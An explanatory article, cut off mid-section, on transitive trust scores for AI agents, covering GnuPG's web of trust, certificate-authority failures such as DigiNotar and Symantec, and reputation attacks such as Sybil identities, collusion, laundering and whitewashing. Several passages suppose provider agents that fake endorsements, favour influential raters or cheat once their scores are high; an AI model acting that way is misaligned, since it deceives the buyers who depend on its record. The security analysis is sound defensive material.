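# Transitive trust scores among AI agents: lessons from webs of trust, certificate authorities and reputation systems

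## What a transitive trust score is and how it can be attacked

A transitive trust score is a number that estimates how far one party can rely on another it has never dealt with. It is calculated from the trust placed in the stranger by others whom the first party knows, either directly or through intermediaries. The idea is decades old in computer security and online commerce, and is now also used among AI agents. These are programs built on an AI model that carry out tasks, and may hire or pay other agents, with little human review of each step.

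Agents already make many such payments, in tiny amounts. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied a 157-day record of 66 million agent transactions on 16 blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers keep jointly. The transactions totaled $6.1 million, or about nine cents each on average. They write that choosing a new provider "remains a core challenge".

Suppose agent A has two dollars to spend on turning a batch of scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. A public directory lists forty agents that offer the service, but A has dealt with none of them and cannot check the work before paying. It could try several on small jobs, but that takes time and money, and a provider that does small jobs well may still cheat on a large one. A score lets A rely on tests that others have already run. *TrustFlow* (2026), a proposal for ranking agents, argues that star ratings, hand-picked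 lists and counts of how often buyers call an agent are easy to game and cannot carry trust from one participant to the next. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, is warier of the whole approach. It advises treating every unknown counterparty on an open network as a possible adversary, because a hostile party can easily manipulate the evidence of its own good conduct.

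### The trust graph

A transitive trust score is calculated from a trust graph, a network in which points represent participants and arrows show how much one participant trusts another. Direct trust is based on a participant's own dealings with another. Transitive trust is trust in a stranger, based on how much intermediaries trust that stranger.

The numbers on the arrows can mean different things. *Trust Is in the Eye of the Beholder* (DeFigueiredo, Barr and Wu, 2008) treats each number as the most money one participant would risk on another's behaviour. *Trust and Reputation Systems* (Jøsang, 2007) uses a common alternative, taken from the sociologist Diego Gambetta, in which the number is one party's subjective probability that another will do what the first depends on it to do. Neither definition requires a program to have feelings. For machines, *Living in an Impossible World* (Christianson,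 2013) suggests replacing "believes" with "is authorised to act as if".

Most systems also apply decay, a rule that weakens trust with each step along a chain or as the evidence ages. Systems differ more sharply in whether their scores are global or personalised. A global score gives each participant the same number for every observer. A personalised score starts from one observer's position in the trust graph, so two observers may get different numbers for the same stranger. DeFigueiredo and colleagues defend personalised scores with the example of Bob, who will never trust his mother-in-law as much as his wife does, however well he gets to know her, because she treats the two of them differently. Averaging the couple's opinions would give a number that is wrong for both.

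A trust root is a participant that is trusted at the outset and from which all other trust derives. For a personalised score, the root may be A itself or a few providers that A's owner has picked. The operator of a global score may pick the roots for everyone.

Whether to rely on something depends on the situation as well as its trust score. In Jøsang's example, a sensible person would refuse to climb down a worn rope from a third-floor window in a fire drill but would use it in a real fire, though the rope is no stronger. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) applies this to agents by separating reputation, a public record of reliability, from trust, a private threshold that varies with the task. It favors a portfolio of signed credentials, each for a particular context, over any single score.

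### A two-step chain, worked through

Say A trusts B at 0.9, and B trusts C at 0.8. A has never met C. The simplest rule multiplies along the chain:

0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

A decay factor of 0.85 for the extra step lowers the score from 0.72 to about 0.61. Scores fall quickly as chains get longer. Ten links of 0.9 each give a score of 0.35 without decay and 0.08 with it. Richters and Peixoto (2011) found in *Trust transitivity in social networks* that trust can spread across the whole of a large random network only if some fraction of the links carry absolute trust (1.0).

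The calculation assumes, among other things, that C gets no credit when B's word turns out to be worthless. Jøsang's notation makes this assumption visible. He splits an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one, and then adds a share of the uncertainty back to belief, based on how strangers generally behave. In the example, belief is 0.72, disbelief 0.18 and uncertainty 0.10. If half of all strangers do good work, the expected value is 0.72 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.77. The same two arrows can therefore yield 0.61, 0.72 or 0.77, depending on conventions that a buyer who sees only the final number cannot detect.

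A larger problem is that A may have based the 0.9 on buying B's work, and B may do good work but judge others badly. DeFigueiredo and colleagues compare this to the difference between a good cook and a good food critic, and they keep a separate graph for each kind of trust. If A had a separate score of 0.5 for B's judgement, the chain would give C a score of 0.40 before decay and 0.34 after it, even though nothing about C had changed.

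Suppose A also trusts a second intermediary, D, at 0.9, and D trusts C at 0.8. If the two chains are independent, the chance that both mislead A is 0.28 × 0.28, or about 0.08, and A's trust in C rises to 0.92. But if B and D both based their opinion on the same review, A has only one piece of evidence, counted twice, and no reason to go above 0.72. Jøsang's remedy is for participants to pass on only what they know first-hand, which also prevents an opinion from returning to its author as if it were new support. Google's PageRank, which ranks web pages by the links between them, does not use this rule and instead divides each page's influence among its outgoing links. AI raters that have not read the same review may still make the same mistakes if they are built on the same language model, and Reid and colleagues note that nobody can verify how many raters on an open network share one.

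### Is trust transitive at all?

People use their friends' opinions of strangers, and DeFigueiredo and colleagues conclude from this that trust is transitive "to some degree". Jøsang is stricter, holding that trust is transitive only under certain conditions. He separates functional trust (C is a good mechanic) from referral trust (B knows how to recommend a good mechanic). A chain of trust is valid if the last link is functional, every earlier link is referral, and the final task falls within the scope of every earlier link. Trusting B to mind a child, for example, is no reason to trust B's recommendation of a mechanic.

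In *Trust and Transitivity* (2010), Falcone and Castelfranchi accept that trust can pass along a chain, but they set stricter conditions. They object that Jøsang's earlier work tests an adviser only for sincerity, when an honest adviser may still be incompetent to judge. Jøsang's 2007 example does require both, however. Their more troublesome point is that C may be equally skilled with every customer but more willing to use that skill for some than for others. If A trusts C because B does, B may be C's friend or an important client, while A is neither. B's confidence may even have made C try harder, and A's business may not have that effect.

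They also give an example of delegated work, which is important for agents that subcontract. John trusts Mary to organise a conference, and Mary hands the registration desk to Peter. John's trust in Mary is not a good reason to hire Peter directly, because Mary may have been quietly fixing Peter's mistakes. Likewise, an agent that checks and repairs its subcontractor's output can earn both of them a good record, but a buyer who goes straight to the subcontractor gets the work unrepaired.

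*Why isn't trust transitive?* (Christianson and Harbison, 1997) objects to any account in which B can add to A's trust assumptions without A's consent, or even A's knowledge. Christianson later explained the risk. Trusting somebody means accepting exposure to them, so if "A trusts B" and "B trusts C" always implied "A trusts C", B could expose A to someone A knows to be an attacker, and A might find out too late. He also shows that a chain of trust can fail even when nobody lies. In his example, Bob recommends Carol, who services his car superbly because she would like to go out with him. Alice takes the advice and gets an inferior deal. A provider agent could do the same by saving its best work for buyers whose ratings have more influence.

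Jøsang and Christianson disagree less than they appear to. Jøsang requires that B tell A about C, and Christianson allows that A may then choose to trust C. Christianson rejects a system that draws that conclusion for A from trust relationships A cannot see. That objection has force against a bare score of 0.61, which doesn't show A who is in the chain or what they were judging. Jøsang's defence of transitivity depends on distinguishing functional from referral trust and on specifying the scope of trust, but he concedes that working systems may have to ignore the distinction or leave out scope because the information is missing or the mathematics becomes too complex.

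### Four ways to cheat a score

So far everyone has been honest. Attackers exploit the same weak points on purpose, and four methods recur.

In a Sybil attack, one party creates many identities to gain influence or escape blame. Reid and colleagues describe an agent that registers many identities and has them vouch for one another, so that a buyer sees a popular provider with many independent supporters. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), a study of one public agent registry, found that ratings it flagged as Sybil had affected most of the agents with scores. If a global score simply counts endorsements, fake identities can raise it just by endorsing one another, whereas if a personalised score follows arrows outward from A, they gain nothing until an honest participant reachable from A trusts one of them. An arrow from an honest participant to an identity the attacker controls is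 called an attack edge. DeFigueiredo and colleagues prove that untrusted parties can manipulate any global score that uses other people's opinions, and that some personalised scores avoid this problem.

In collusion, separate participants coordinate their ratings or vouching to mislead others, for instance by trading praise or disparaging a competitor. Collusion is harder to rule out than a Sybil attack because it needs no fake identities, so checking that every identity belongs to a different person would not detect it.

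Reputation laundering uses trust earned in one place, role or skill to make untrustworthy behaviour elsewhere look trustworthy. An agent might translate thousands of short texts well for a few cents each, then use those accurate ratings to win work managing money. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (2026) studies laundering across skills and classes it as a variant of the Sybil and whitewashing attacks. The worry is older than AI agents. In *Quantifying and qualifying trust*, Pavlovic (2010) wrote that breaches of trust are normal and the real problem is that trust can be "farmed, transferred, marketed, and hijacked" in order to be breached.

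Whitewashing means dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models the choice by comparing the immediate gain from cheating once with the future income the old reputation would have earned plus the cost of getting back into business. An agent that makes $10 a day and can rebuild its standing in twenty days loses about $200 by starting again, so it comes out ahead if it can run off with $500. In the model, a better and longer record also attracts more business. This raises both the value of staying honest and the amount a cheat could take, so the temptation to cheat can be greatest when an agent's score is high.

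### Douceur's argument about fake identities

Whitewashing and Sybil attacks both depend on identities being easy to create, so one defence is to make sure that each identity belongs to a different party. Douceur argued in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that this is practically impossible in a large network without a central authority to vouch for identities.

Douceur's "The Sybil Attack" distinguishes an entity, the actual party, from an identity, the name under which it appears. Without an authority, a participant can test newcomers itself or accept the word of identities it has already admitted. The only direct test is to set a task that one entity could not do for two identities at once, such as solving a hard puzzle within a time limit or storing a large amount of random data. Such tests measure resources, which are unequally distributed. The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest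 member, so an attacker with 10,000 times that member's computing power can pass as 10,000 members. All identities must also be tested simultaneously. Otherwise, the attacker can solve one puzzle after another under different names, without limit.

Vouching makes a system easier to attack. If the rule is to admit anyone whom five admitted identities support, an attacker with five identities inside can use them to vouch for any number of others. Even an attacker with the resources for only one identity can get many accepted if honest members run their tests at different times, by presenting a different identity to each group of five. With 10,000 honest members, that makes 2,000 accepted identities. Douceur says the PGP web of trust, in which users vouch for one another's encryption keys, has this weakness, because a Sybil attack on the first generation of identities undermines every later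 voucher.

To keep Sybils out, therefore, all participants would need nearly identical resources, all of them would have to test all identities at the same moment, and each identity would need more vouchers than there are bad participants in the whole system. Douceur calls these conditions neither justifiable nor achievable at scale. His result is stronger because his model otherwise favours defenders, since messages always arrive and nobody can jam the network. But the model assumes that participants begin as complete strangers, and it covers only whether fakes can get in. A personalised score starts from trust roots that A knows by other means, and it may let fakes in but give them little weight.

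A new software identity costs almost nothing. Douceur observes that a hash of a public key, a short string computed from a cryptographic key, can serve as an identity, and a program can generate thousands of such keys. A human fraudster still has to write the false reviews and keep the personas apart, which is why, as Reid and colleagues mention, sellers hire teams to do it. An agent's owner can copy the whole agent. Each copy has the original's skills, so all the copies can do real jobs and build up real records at the same time, and Gatta and colleagues point out that software can run and coordinate them all. An identity costs real money only if the system attaches a charge to it, such as a fee or a deposit. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, an average of nearly ninety agents each. Reid and colleagues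 take this as some evidence of fabricated identities, though a person may also run many agents openly.

They suggest allowing each person only one root credential and tying every agent to an accountable owner, so that a thousand endorsements from one owner's agents count as one. Both controls require an authority, which Douceur's argument assumes is absent. Somebody has to check the passports or phone numbers, and Reid and colleagues admit that such checks are not easy to scale.

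## The PGP web of trust: users vouching for one another's keys

PGP (Pretty Good Privacy) is a program for encrypting and signing messages, which the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released in 1991. Each user has a public key and a private key. Other people use the public key, which the user hands out freely, to encrypt messages to that user and check the user's signatures. The user decrypts and signs messages with the private key. Only the holder of the private key can read an encrypted message, but the encryption does not establish who that holder is. Anyone can create a key under someone else's name and email address, and then read the messages that people encrypt to it.

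Two people who meet can rule this out by comparing fingerprints, which are short strings computed from their keys. People who cannot meet need someone else to vouch for the keys. On the web, organisations called certificate authorities do this by confirming which key belongs to which site. Zimmermann wanted users to be able to do without such organisations. In the manual for PGP 2.0 (1992), he proposed that users sign one another's keys and each choose whose signatures to accept. He expected this to produce "a decentralized fault-tolerant web of confidence", which became known as the web of trust.

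### How GnuPG decides that a key is valid

GnuPG, a free program that works with the same kind of keys, has largely replaced PGP. *The GNU Privacy Handbook* (1999) sets out its rules, which separate two judgements. The first is whether a key belongs to the person named on it. A user who has checked this signs the key, and anyone can see the signature. The second is how carefully that person checks other people's keys before signing them. The user records this as owner trust, which can be unknown, none, marginal or full. (A further level, ultimate, is for the user's own keys.) Owner trust is stored in a private file on the user's computer, so the people rated can't see their ratings.

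By default, GnuPG treats a key as valid if it meets two conditions:

1. The user has signed it, or one fully trusted person has, or three marginally trusted people have. The signers' own keys must be valid too.
2. The chain of signatures from the user's key to this one is at most five steps long.

Users can change all of these numbers. Suppose Maya has met Bea, Carl and Dev, compared fingerprints with them and signed their keys. She gives Bea full owner trust because she knows Bea is meticulous, and she gives Carl and Dev marginal trust. She has never met Uma, Tom or Ravi.

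| Key | Who has signed it | Maya's owner trust in its holder | Valid for Maya? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bea's | Maya | full | yes |
| Carl's | Maya | marginal | yes |
| Dev's | Maya | marginal | yes |
| Uma's | Bea | unknown | yes |
| Tom's | Carl, Dev, Uma | unknown | no |
| Ravi's | Uma | unknown | no |

Uma's key is valid because Bea has signed it. Tom's key has three signatures, but Maya has rated only two of the signers, both as marginal, so it is one marginal signature short of being valid. Ravi's key is not valid, even though Uma has signed it and her own key is valid. Maya knows that Uma's key belongs to Uma, but not whether Uma checks other people's keys carefully. If Maya later gives Uma marginal trust, Tom's key gains its third marginal signer and becomes valid, but Ravi's does not. If Maya gives Uma full trust, both keys become valid.

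The result is a personalised score with only a few possible values. Another user with the same six keys but different opinions of their holders would get different answers. Validity does not decline gradually with distance. A key five steps away can be as valid as one Bea signed, but a key six steps away is not valid at all. A five-step chain has four signers besides Maya. If each checks properly nine times in ten, the chance that all four did so is only about 0.66, yet GnuPG would still show the key as fully valid.

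The rule resists fake identities better than Douceur's criticism of PGP might suggest. A thousand invented people can sign one another's keys without affecting Maya, because GnuPG disregards every signer she has not rated. An attacker has to fool either Bea or three people with the same rating as Carl. Fooling three people may be easier than it sounds, since all three may have glanced at the same forged passport at the same event.

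Bea's signature on Uma's key certifies only that the key is Uma's, so Bea could sign it in good conscience even if she thought Uma was dishonest. Owner trust isn't passed along either. Maya's full trust in Bea covers Bea's signatures, but it doesn't tell Maya whether Bea trusts Uma's judgement. In Jøsang's terms, owner trust is referral trust with a very narrow scope, and GnuPG users must supply it for each intermediary themselves. This requirement also answers Christianson's complaint about systems that extend a person's trust without consent. If a directory of AI agents turned signatures like these into a trust score, an agent could score highly because many parties had confirmed its name, even though none had ever hired it.

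A user who wants to delegate trust can issue a trust signature, which has a depth. At depth one, Maya's trust signature on Bea's key certifies the key and also makes Bea an introducer, whose signatures count for Maya and for anyone who relies on Maya as an introducer. At depth two, Bea can also appoint introducers of her own. Maya can limit this trust to addresses in one domain, such as her employer's. A long chain of trust signatures works much like a certificate authority with its subordinates.

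### Few users and careless signers

The design was hard to use. In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (1999), Whitten and Tygar gave twelve people 90 minutes to send signed and encrypted email with PGP 5.0. Four succeeded, and three accidentally sent the secret message unencrypted. The tasks did not even require them to understand owner trust. Even in the *Kernel Maintainer PGP guide*, which is written for people who build operating systems, Ryabitsev warns that "very few people understand how the Web of Trust works".

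Most PGP keys were never usefully connected to the web of trust. Enthusiasts measured the web by its strong set, which a contributor to the Linux Kernel Mailing List (2011) defined as the largest set of keys in which a path of signatures leads from any key to any other. Ulrich, Holz and colleagues analysed about 2.7 million public keys in *Investigating the OpenPGP Web of Trust* (2011) and found roughly 45,000, less than 2%, in the strong set.

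Membership of the strong set became a status symbol, which people could earn at keysigning parties, where strangers inspect one another's passports and key fingerprints. Jon Masters, a kernel developer, told the Linux Kernel Mailing List that he had stopped going because the parties were "mostly a show". The reply to him listed more practical faults, including that some people checked a fingerprint at the party but later downloaded the key and signed it without checking again, by which time somebody could have swapped it.

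Frank Eigler took the objection further on the Linux Kernel Mailing List. He wrote that someone who sees a stranger's signature on a key has no proof of how rigorously that stranger investigated, so the reliable part of the web is "only one hop deep". He was told that owner trust exists for this purpose, since a user can tell GnuPG to ignore people who sign carelessly. That is correct, but most of his objection still holds. A user who sets owner trust honestly has to know something about every intermediary, and few people know much about the habits of a friend's friend's friend. Guessing instead allows longer chains but makes the results less reliable.

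### Cloned identifiers and flooded keys

People seldom read all forty characters of a key's fingerprint, and many used only the last eight, called the short identifier. In 2014 Richard Klafter and Eric Swanson showed that an ordinary graphics card could produce a new key with any chosen short identifier in about four seconds, and they made a counterfeit of every key in the strong set. In 2016 someone uploaded the counterfeits to the keyservers, the public directories from which users fetched one another's keys. Anyone who searched for the key of Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, by its short identifier could then find two keys with his name on them. The false one also had signatures under familiar names, because the other counterfeits had signed it.

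This was a Sybil attack on a whole community at once. The counterfeit keys vouched only for one another, with no attack edge from a real user, so GnuPG did not calculate any of them to be valid. The people at risk were those who compared eight characters by eye and checked nothing else.

The June 2019 attack was cruder and did more damage. The keyservers let anyone add a signature to anyone else's key. They also never deleted anything, a rule from the 1990s meant to stop governments from forcing operators to remove keys. Unknown attackers added tens of thousands of bogus signatures to the keys of Robert Hansen and Daniel Kahn Gillmor, two well-known members of the PGP community. Hansen warned that keyservers would pass on keys with up to about 150,000 signatures, far more than GnuPG could handle, so merely fetching such a key could bring a user's installation to a halt, even if the signatures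 deceived no one.

GnuPG's developers responded within weeks. Since version 2.2.17, released that July, the program has by default ignored all third-party signatures when it fetches a key from a keyserver. This made the flooding harmless, but it also cut off the supply of signatures on which the web of trust depended. A signature from Bea now reaches Maya only if someone sends it to her by another route. Ryabitsev reports that the old keyserver networks have since gone "mostly dark".

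He recommends combining the web of trust with trust on first use, which GnuPG has offered since version 2.2. The program accepts the first key it sees for an address and warns the user if a different one appears later. This requires no intermediaries, but it does not protect the user if the first key belonged to an impostor.

### The Linux kernel's keyring

In December 2025 the cryptographer Peter Gutmann asked on a security mailing list whether anything uses the "cobweb of trust". One reader replied with the example of the keyring of Debian, a volunteer-run version of Linux, and Funk (2025) added the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

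The kernel's web of trust began after intruders compromised kernel.org, the site that distributes the code, and its administrators had to work out which developers to let back in. In *kernel.org status*, Anvin (2011) asked developers for keys that other developers had signed. Ryabitsev explains that the administrators have since assumed that any of their machines may be compromised at any time, and have trusted the developers' signatures on the code.

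In 2025 the kernel developer keyring held about 602 keys, each within five steps of Torvalds's own. According to kernel.org's *Kernel developer PGP keyring*, a new key needs at least one signature from someone already in the keyring, so that a chain of signatures links it to Torvalds. A kernel.org account requires signatures from two existing account holders. Torvalds is in effect the trust root, and users are instructed to give his key full owner trust. Because owner trust is not passed on, this alone makes only the keys he signed himself valid on a user's machine, not all 602. The longer chains mainly determine who gets into the keyring, and after that users rely on whoever maintains it.

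The meaning of a signature has also shifted. In the 2011 debate quoted in Kletnieks (2011), Eigler asked what threat the passport checks were meant to address. Kernel.org's *Getting a kernel.org account* now tells signers that signing amounts to stating "I have worked with this person and I vouch for their identity", and that government documents are not the point. Developers who cannot meet may arrange signatures by video call. The newcomer reads the fingerprint aloud on webcam while the signers chat about patches and old discussions, because the keyring is an attractive enough target for attackers to try deepfakes. Shared memories of code review would be harder for an impostor to fake than a passport. They are also some evidence of competence, though a signature still does not guarantee how the key's owner will behave.

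All this takes steady human labour. Ryabitsev and a few others add and update keys by hand, and account holders get reminders 30, 10 and 3 days before a key expires. *The PGP Web of Trust in the kernel and SHA-1* (Kleine-König, 2025) points out that many of the community's signatures are old and rely on SHA-1, a method of condensing data before signing it that GnuPG no longer considers secure. Leurent and Peyrin showed in 2020 that an attacker could prepare two keys with different names so that a SHA-1 signature on one would also be valid for the other. Discarding the old signatures removes links from the graph, and people can restore them only by meeting and signing again. Kleine-König was advertising a keysigning session at a conference in Nice, for which participants should bring a pen and, despite kernel.org's guidance, a passport.

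The keyring works for a few hundred people who read one another's code, agree on one root and have a keeper who knows the community, but an open market of AI agents has none of these conditions.

### A replacement built on personhood

The push to replace the keyring came from the Linux Foundation, the non-profit that supports the kernel. In October 2024 its chief executive, Jim Zemlin, asked for a better way to show that developers are real people with real relationships, citing the backdoor that a patient impostor had planted in the xz compression software. LF Decentralized Trust's *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF*, a progress report from the foundation's identity branch, identifies two faults in the present web of trust: it works only if everyone can see who has signed whose key, and extending it to the tens of thousands of other open-source projects would take too much manual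 work.

The proposed design has two main parts. A personhood credential is a digital certificate from an issuer that gives only one to each person. It lets holders prove they are real people without revealing anything else. To do this, it uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true while keeping the evidence secret. A verifiable relationship credential is one party's signed statement that it has a relationship with another, and it replaces the PGP signature.

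Affinidi is building much of the software for a scheme it calls Linux ID. A newcomer to the kernel would first get a credential from an issuer, and Affinidi's *The Linux Kernel Trusts Your Code. Should It Trust You?* suggests an employer, a government or the Linux Foundation for this role. The newcomer would then meet a maintainer, and software acting for each of them would open a private channel, using identifiers that only the two of them share, and exchange relationship credentials. Finally, the kernel community would issue a membership credential, which the newcomer could also show to other projects. OpenVTC, the package meant to run all this, is a "VTC in a box", where VTC stands for verifiable trust community. The First Person Cooperative wants to link such communities in a worldwide First Person Network.

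Some of this fixes real defects. A PGP user who changes keys must collect signatures again, whereas the new identifiers stay the same when their keys change. Relationship credentials expire, and the maintainer who issued one can withdraw it. The limit of one credential per person is aimed at Sybil attacks, but it brings back the authority that Zimmermann wanted to avoid and Douceur thought unavoidable. It also applies only within one issuer, so someone with credentials from both an employer and a government has two.

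PGP signatures are public, so an outsider can see that two people who vouched for a newcomer work in the same office. A proof that two unnamed members have vouched for someone hides this, unless the designers also find a way to prove that the two are independent. Letting people carry membership from project to project could also allow reputation laundering. Affinidi's chief executive, Glenn Gore, claims only that the system "raises the cost" of an attack, and a saboteur can still be a real and unique person.

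There is little evidence from use so far. In February 2026 about 200 people tried the technology at a one-day event, exchanging credentials through an app. LF Decentralized Trust counts over 650 new connections between people and over 250 between people and AI agents. Affinidi reports 251 "peer-to-peer" connections and 148 relationship credentials, so one of them has probably mislabelled a figure. The event showed that newcomers can operate the app, but it did not test whether the technology resists false identities, because nobody there was trying to get one accepted.

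The charter of the group drafting the standards, ToIP's *Decentralized Trust Graph Working Group*, covers trust between people, organisations and AI agents. The software that exchanges credentials for a user may itself be an AI agent. The group set 2026 target dates for its technical specifications, but its risk assessment and harm-prevention requirements were still marked "TBD".

Kernel developers have shown little enthusiasm for the new trust graph. When Leemhuis posted extracts from the progress report on the kernel's social network, a user called krzk asked whether it was just the PGP web of trust, "like a 30 year old thing". Leemhuis answered that the new graph was supposed to fix the old one's problems with automation and scale, but that he hadn't cared enough to look into whether it would. Krzk is right that the basic requirement hasn't changed, since somebody still has to know the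 newcomer and be willing to sign. Better software makes signatures quicker to create and easier to undo, but it can't make signers careful, and easier signing may well produce more careless signatures.

The proposal was due for its main test in Prague in October 2026. *Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood* (Reed, Gore and Montgomery, 2026), an entry in the Linux Plumbers Conference programme for 7 October, promised a full demonstration and described the system as ready for kernel.org to adopt. The foundation hoped that maintainers would review a version made for the kernel at their own summit the next day. The keyring it would replace is in active use. Its change log, *Kernel developers PGP keys*, shows Ryabitsev adding seven developers' keys within roughly two weeks and Kleine-König removing SHA-1 signatures, some of which had been added by mistake.

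## Certificate authorities: trust delegated down a chain

PGP left each user to decide whose signatures to accept, but on the web the makers of browsers and operating systems decide for everyone by choosing which certificate authorities to trust. These companies and public bodies issue certificates, which are signed statements that a particular public key belongs to a particular domain name.

### How a browser accepts a website

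Each browser relies on a list of root authorities, called a root store, and these are its trust roots. A root's private key is too valuable for daily use, so its owner normally keeps it offline and uses it only to sign certificates for intermediate authorities. An intermediate, which the same company or another one may run, signs the certificates of ordinary websites. When someone opens bank.example, the site sends its own certificate and the intermediate's, and the browser checks that:

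1. the site's certificate lists bank.example, has not expired and has a valid signature from the intermediate;
2. the intermediate's certificate permits it to sign other certificates and has a valid signature from the root;
3. the root is in the root store.

The site must also prove that it holds the private key matching its certificate. The page opens if every check succeeds; otherwise, the user gets a warning.

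An intermediate can appoint further intermediates, and a certificate three steps from the root counts as much as one the root signed directly. Trust passes down the chain without decay, as it does in GnuPG within its five-step limit. But GnuPG users rate each signer themselves. With certificate authorities, whoever signs an intermediate's certificate also gives it the power to vouch for others, so browser users depend on companies they have never heard of.

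An authority can certify any domain unless something restricts it. Even if a bank picks the most careful authority available, an attacker can still impersonate it through the least careful one. Suppose a root store holds 150 roots, each with an independent 1% chance of failing in a given year. The chance that at least one fails that year is 1 − 0.99^150, or about 78%. If each root had only a 0.1% chance of failing, it would still be about 14%. A browser accepts a certificate that has just one valid chain, so each extra root gives an attacker another way in.

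### DigiNotar: 531 false certificates

DigiNotar, which Dutch notaries set up in 1998, was a small authority whose certificates browsers accepted worldwide. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the final report by the security firm Fox-IT, reconstructs how it failed. An intruder broke into the company's public web servers on 17 June 2011, reached the part of the network that held the certificate servers on 1 July, and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. The intruder eventually controlled all eight certificate servers. They were in a highly secured room, but Fox-IT's interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), found that a single username and weak password gave access to them all.

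Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates, for names including Facebook, Skype and the CIA, and warned that the list was incomplete. One covered every address ending in google.com. In August somebody used it to impersonate Google, mainly to people in Iran, and could have read their email and stolen their passwords. Browsers that received the certificate queried DigiNotar to check whether it was still valid. The queries came from 298,140 IP addresses, 95% of them Iranian. The number of people affected is uncertain, since several users can share an IP address and one user can have several.

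DigiNotar had discovered the intrusion on 19 July, when staff repaired a routine test that had stopped working. It revoked the false certificates it could find. On 28 July it learned that someone in Iran had checked one of them, but it did not alert the public. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, criticised DigiNotar in *Operation Black Tulip* for not promptly telling its customers or the authorities. The news came out on 28 August, forty days after the discovery, when a Gmail user in Iran asked on a Google forum about a warning from Chrome. Chrome had caught the false certificate because Google had built extra checks for its own sites into the browser, so it did not rely only on the chain of trust.

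Revocation had not helped, because DigiNotar had no record of the Google certificate and so could not cancel it. When a browser checked an unknown serial number, DigiNotar's server normally returned "good". On 1 September the company changed the server to reject every certificate missing from its records. But the intruder had tampered with the logs and might have made certificates that differed from genuine ones only in their keys. Hoogstraaten and colleagues concluded that nobody could rely on any certificate from the affected authorities. The Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar on 3 September, most browser makers that still trusted the company did the same, and a court declared it bankrupt on 20 September.

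### Symantec: too large to remove quickly

Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*, a record kept by the maker of Firefox, shows that between 2009 and 2015 Symantec's staff issued test certificates for domains the company did not own, including some of Google's. No break-in was involved, and Symantec dismissed three employees. In January 2017 a message on a public mailing list reported more questionable certificates, and the investigation led to four partner companies that could issue certificates in Symantec's name. These certificates did not show that a partner had issued them.

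Employees at CrossCert, Symantec's Korean partner, had overridden warnings in Symantec's software. Symantec had no process for reviewing the overrides and relied instead on outside audits of its partners. But CrossCert had narrowed its audit to save money, another partner had used an unlicensed auditor, and a third had never had the audit that covers website certificates. Browser makers relied on Symantec, which relied on auditors, some of whom had not examined the relevant work.

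Mozilla counted 127 confirmed errors at CrossCert, whereas Google wrote in March 2017 of at least 30,000 wrongly issued certificates. Google's figure roughly matches the number of certificates from the four partners that still needed rechecking, so it probably includes many that were accurate but had not been properly verified. Both counts matter because a few bad certificates can do great harm, and without reliable records nobody can separate them from the good ones.

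Symantec had also extended trust by accident. From 2009 it repeatedly signed a certificate for a hub that linked the US government's many internal authorities. As far as Mozilla could tell, this made every certificate in the government's system acceptable to browsers, including those from unaudited authorities. Symantec apparently did not realise this until an outsider pointed it out in early 2016. The case fits Christianson's worry that B could expose A to strangers without A's knowledge, with Symantec as B.

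Browsers stopped trusting DigiNotar within days, but they took almost two years to remove Symantec. In January 2015, Symantec had issued more than 30% of all valid certificates, and some older devices accepted few other authorities. Google feared that sudden removal would show people so many warnings that they would learn to ignore them. It also expected users to blame whichever browser acted first. Some website owners objected that even a gradual removal would punish them for Symantec's mistakes.

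Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) set out the final timetable. In April 2018 Chrome would reject certificates that Symantec had issued before June 2016, and in October 2018 it would reject the rest. The plan exempted a few intermediates that other companies ran under Symantec's roots. Those companies included Google and Apple, which were both helping to decide what would happen to Symantec. Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert.

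Even with a year's notice and free replacements from DigiCert, many sites kept their old Symantec certificates. Mozilla's *Delaying Further Symantec TLS Certificate Distrust* (2018) postponed Firefox's final step because well over 1% of the million most popular sites still used them. The last ten Symantec-family roots listed in Mozilla's *CA/Additional Trust Changes* stayed in Firefox's root store until December 2020. An authority that many others depend on is therefore harder to remove and can misbehave for longer.

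### WoSign and StartCom: a concealed purchase

WoSign, a Chinese certificate authority, made elementary errors. Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues* describes a customer who controlled one page hosted by GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and obtained a certificate for github.com itself. A flaw in WoSign's software let applicants prove control of one domain and then add any other to the order.

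WoSign's deception over certificate dates was worse. Authorities had agreed to stop using SHA-1, the outdated method that also weakens old PGP signatures, from 1 January 2016. Browsers enforced the ban by checking each certificate's start date, which the issuing authority writes itself. Mozilla's *WoSign and StartCom* found 62 SHA-1 certificates dated Sunday, 20 December 2015. WoSign's staff normally issued this type by hand on working days, with a visible lunch break, but the times on these were scattered across all 24 hours. A public log had independently timestamped six of them 10 to 28 days after the dates WoSign had written. WoSign admitted that those six were faulty but blamed delays and a software bug.

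On 1 November 2015, WoSign took full ownership of StartCom, an Israeli certificate authority, through companies in Britain and Hong Kong. Mozilla's rules required WoSign to disclose the sale, but it denied that ownership had changed and later called the purchase an "equity investment". The change was visible in StartCom's certificates. From December, their serial numbers had the same odd pattern as WoSign's, and the days when StartCom issued few certificates moved from Friday and Saturday, the Israeli weekend, to Saturday and Sunday.

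StartCom then appeared to backdate certificates too. In June 2016, a day after an Australian payments company's old SHA-1 certificate expired, a new one from StartCom turned up in a public log. It was dated 20 December 2015, when StartCom's website was closed for an upgrade. Google (2016) concluded that WoSign had knowingly broken the rules and that the managers of both companies had tried to mislead browser makers about the purchase. Google and Mozilla stopped accepting new certificates from either company.

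### Certinomis: cross-signing as reputation laundering

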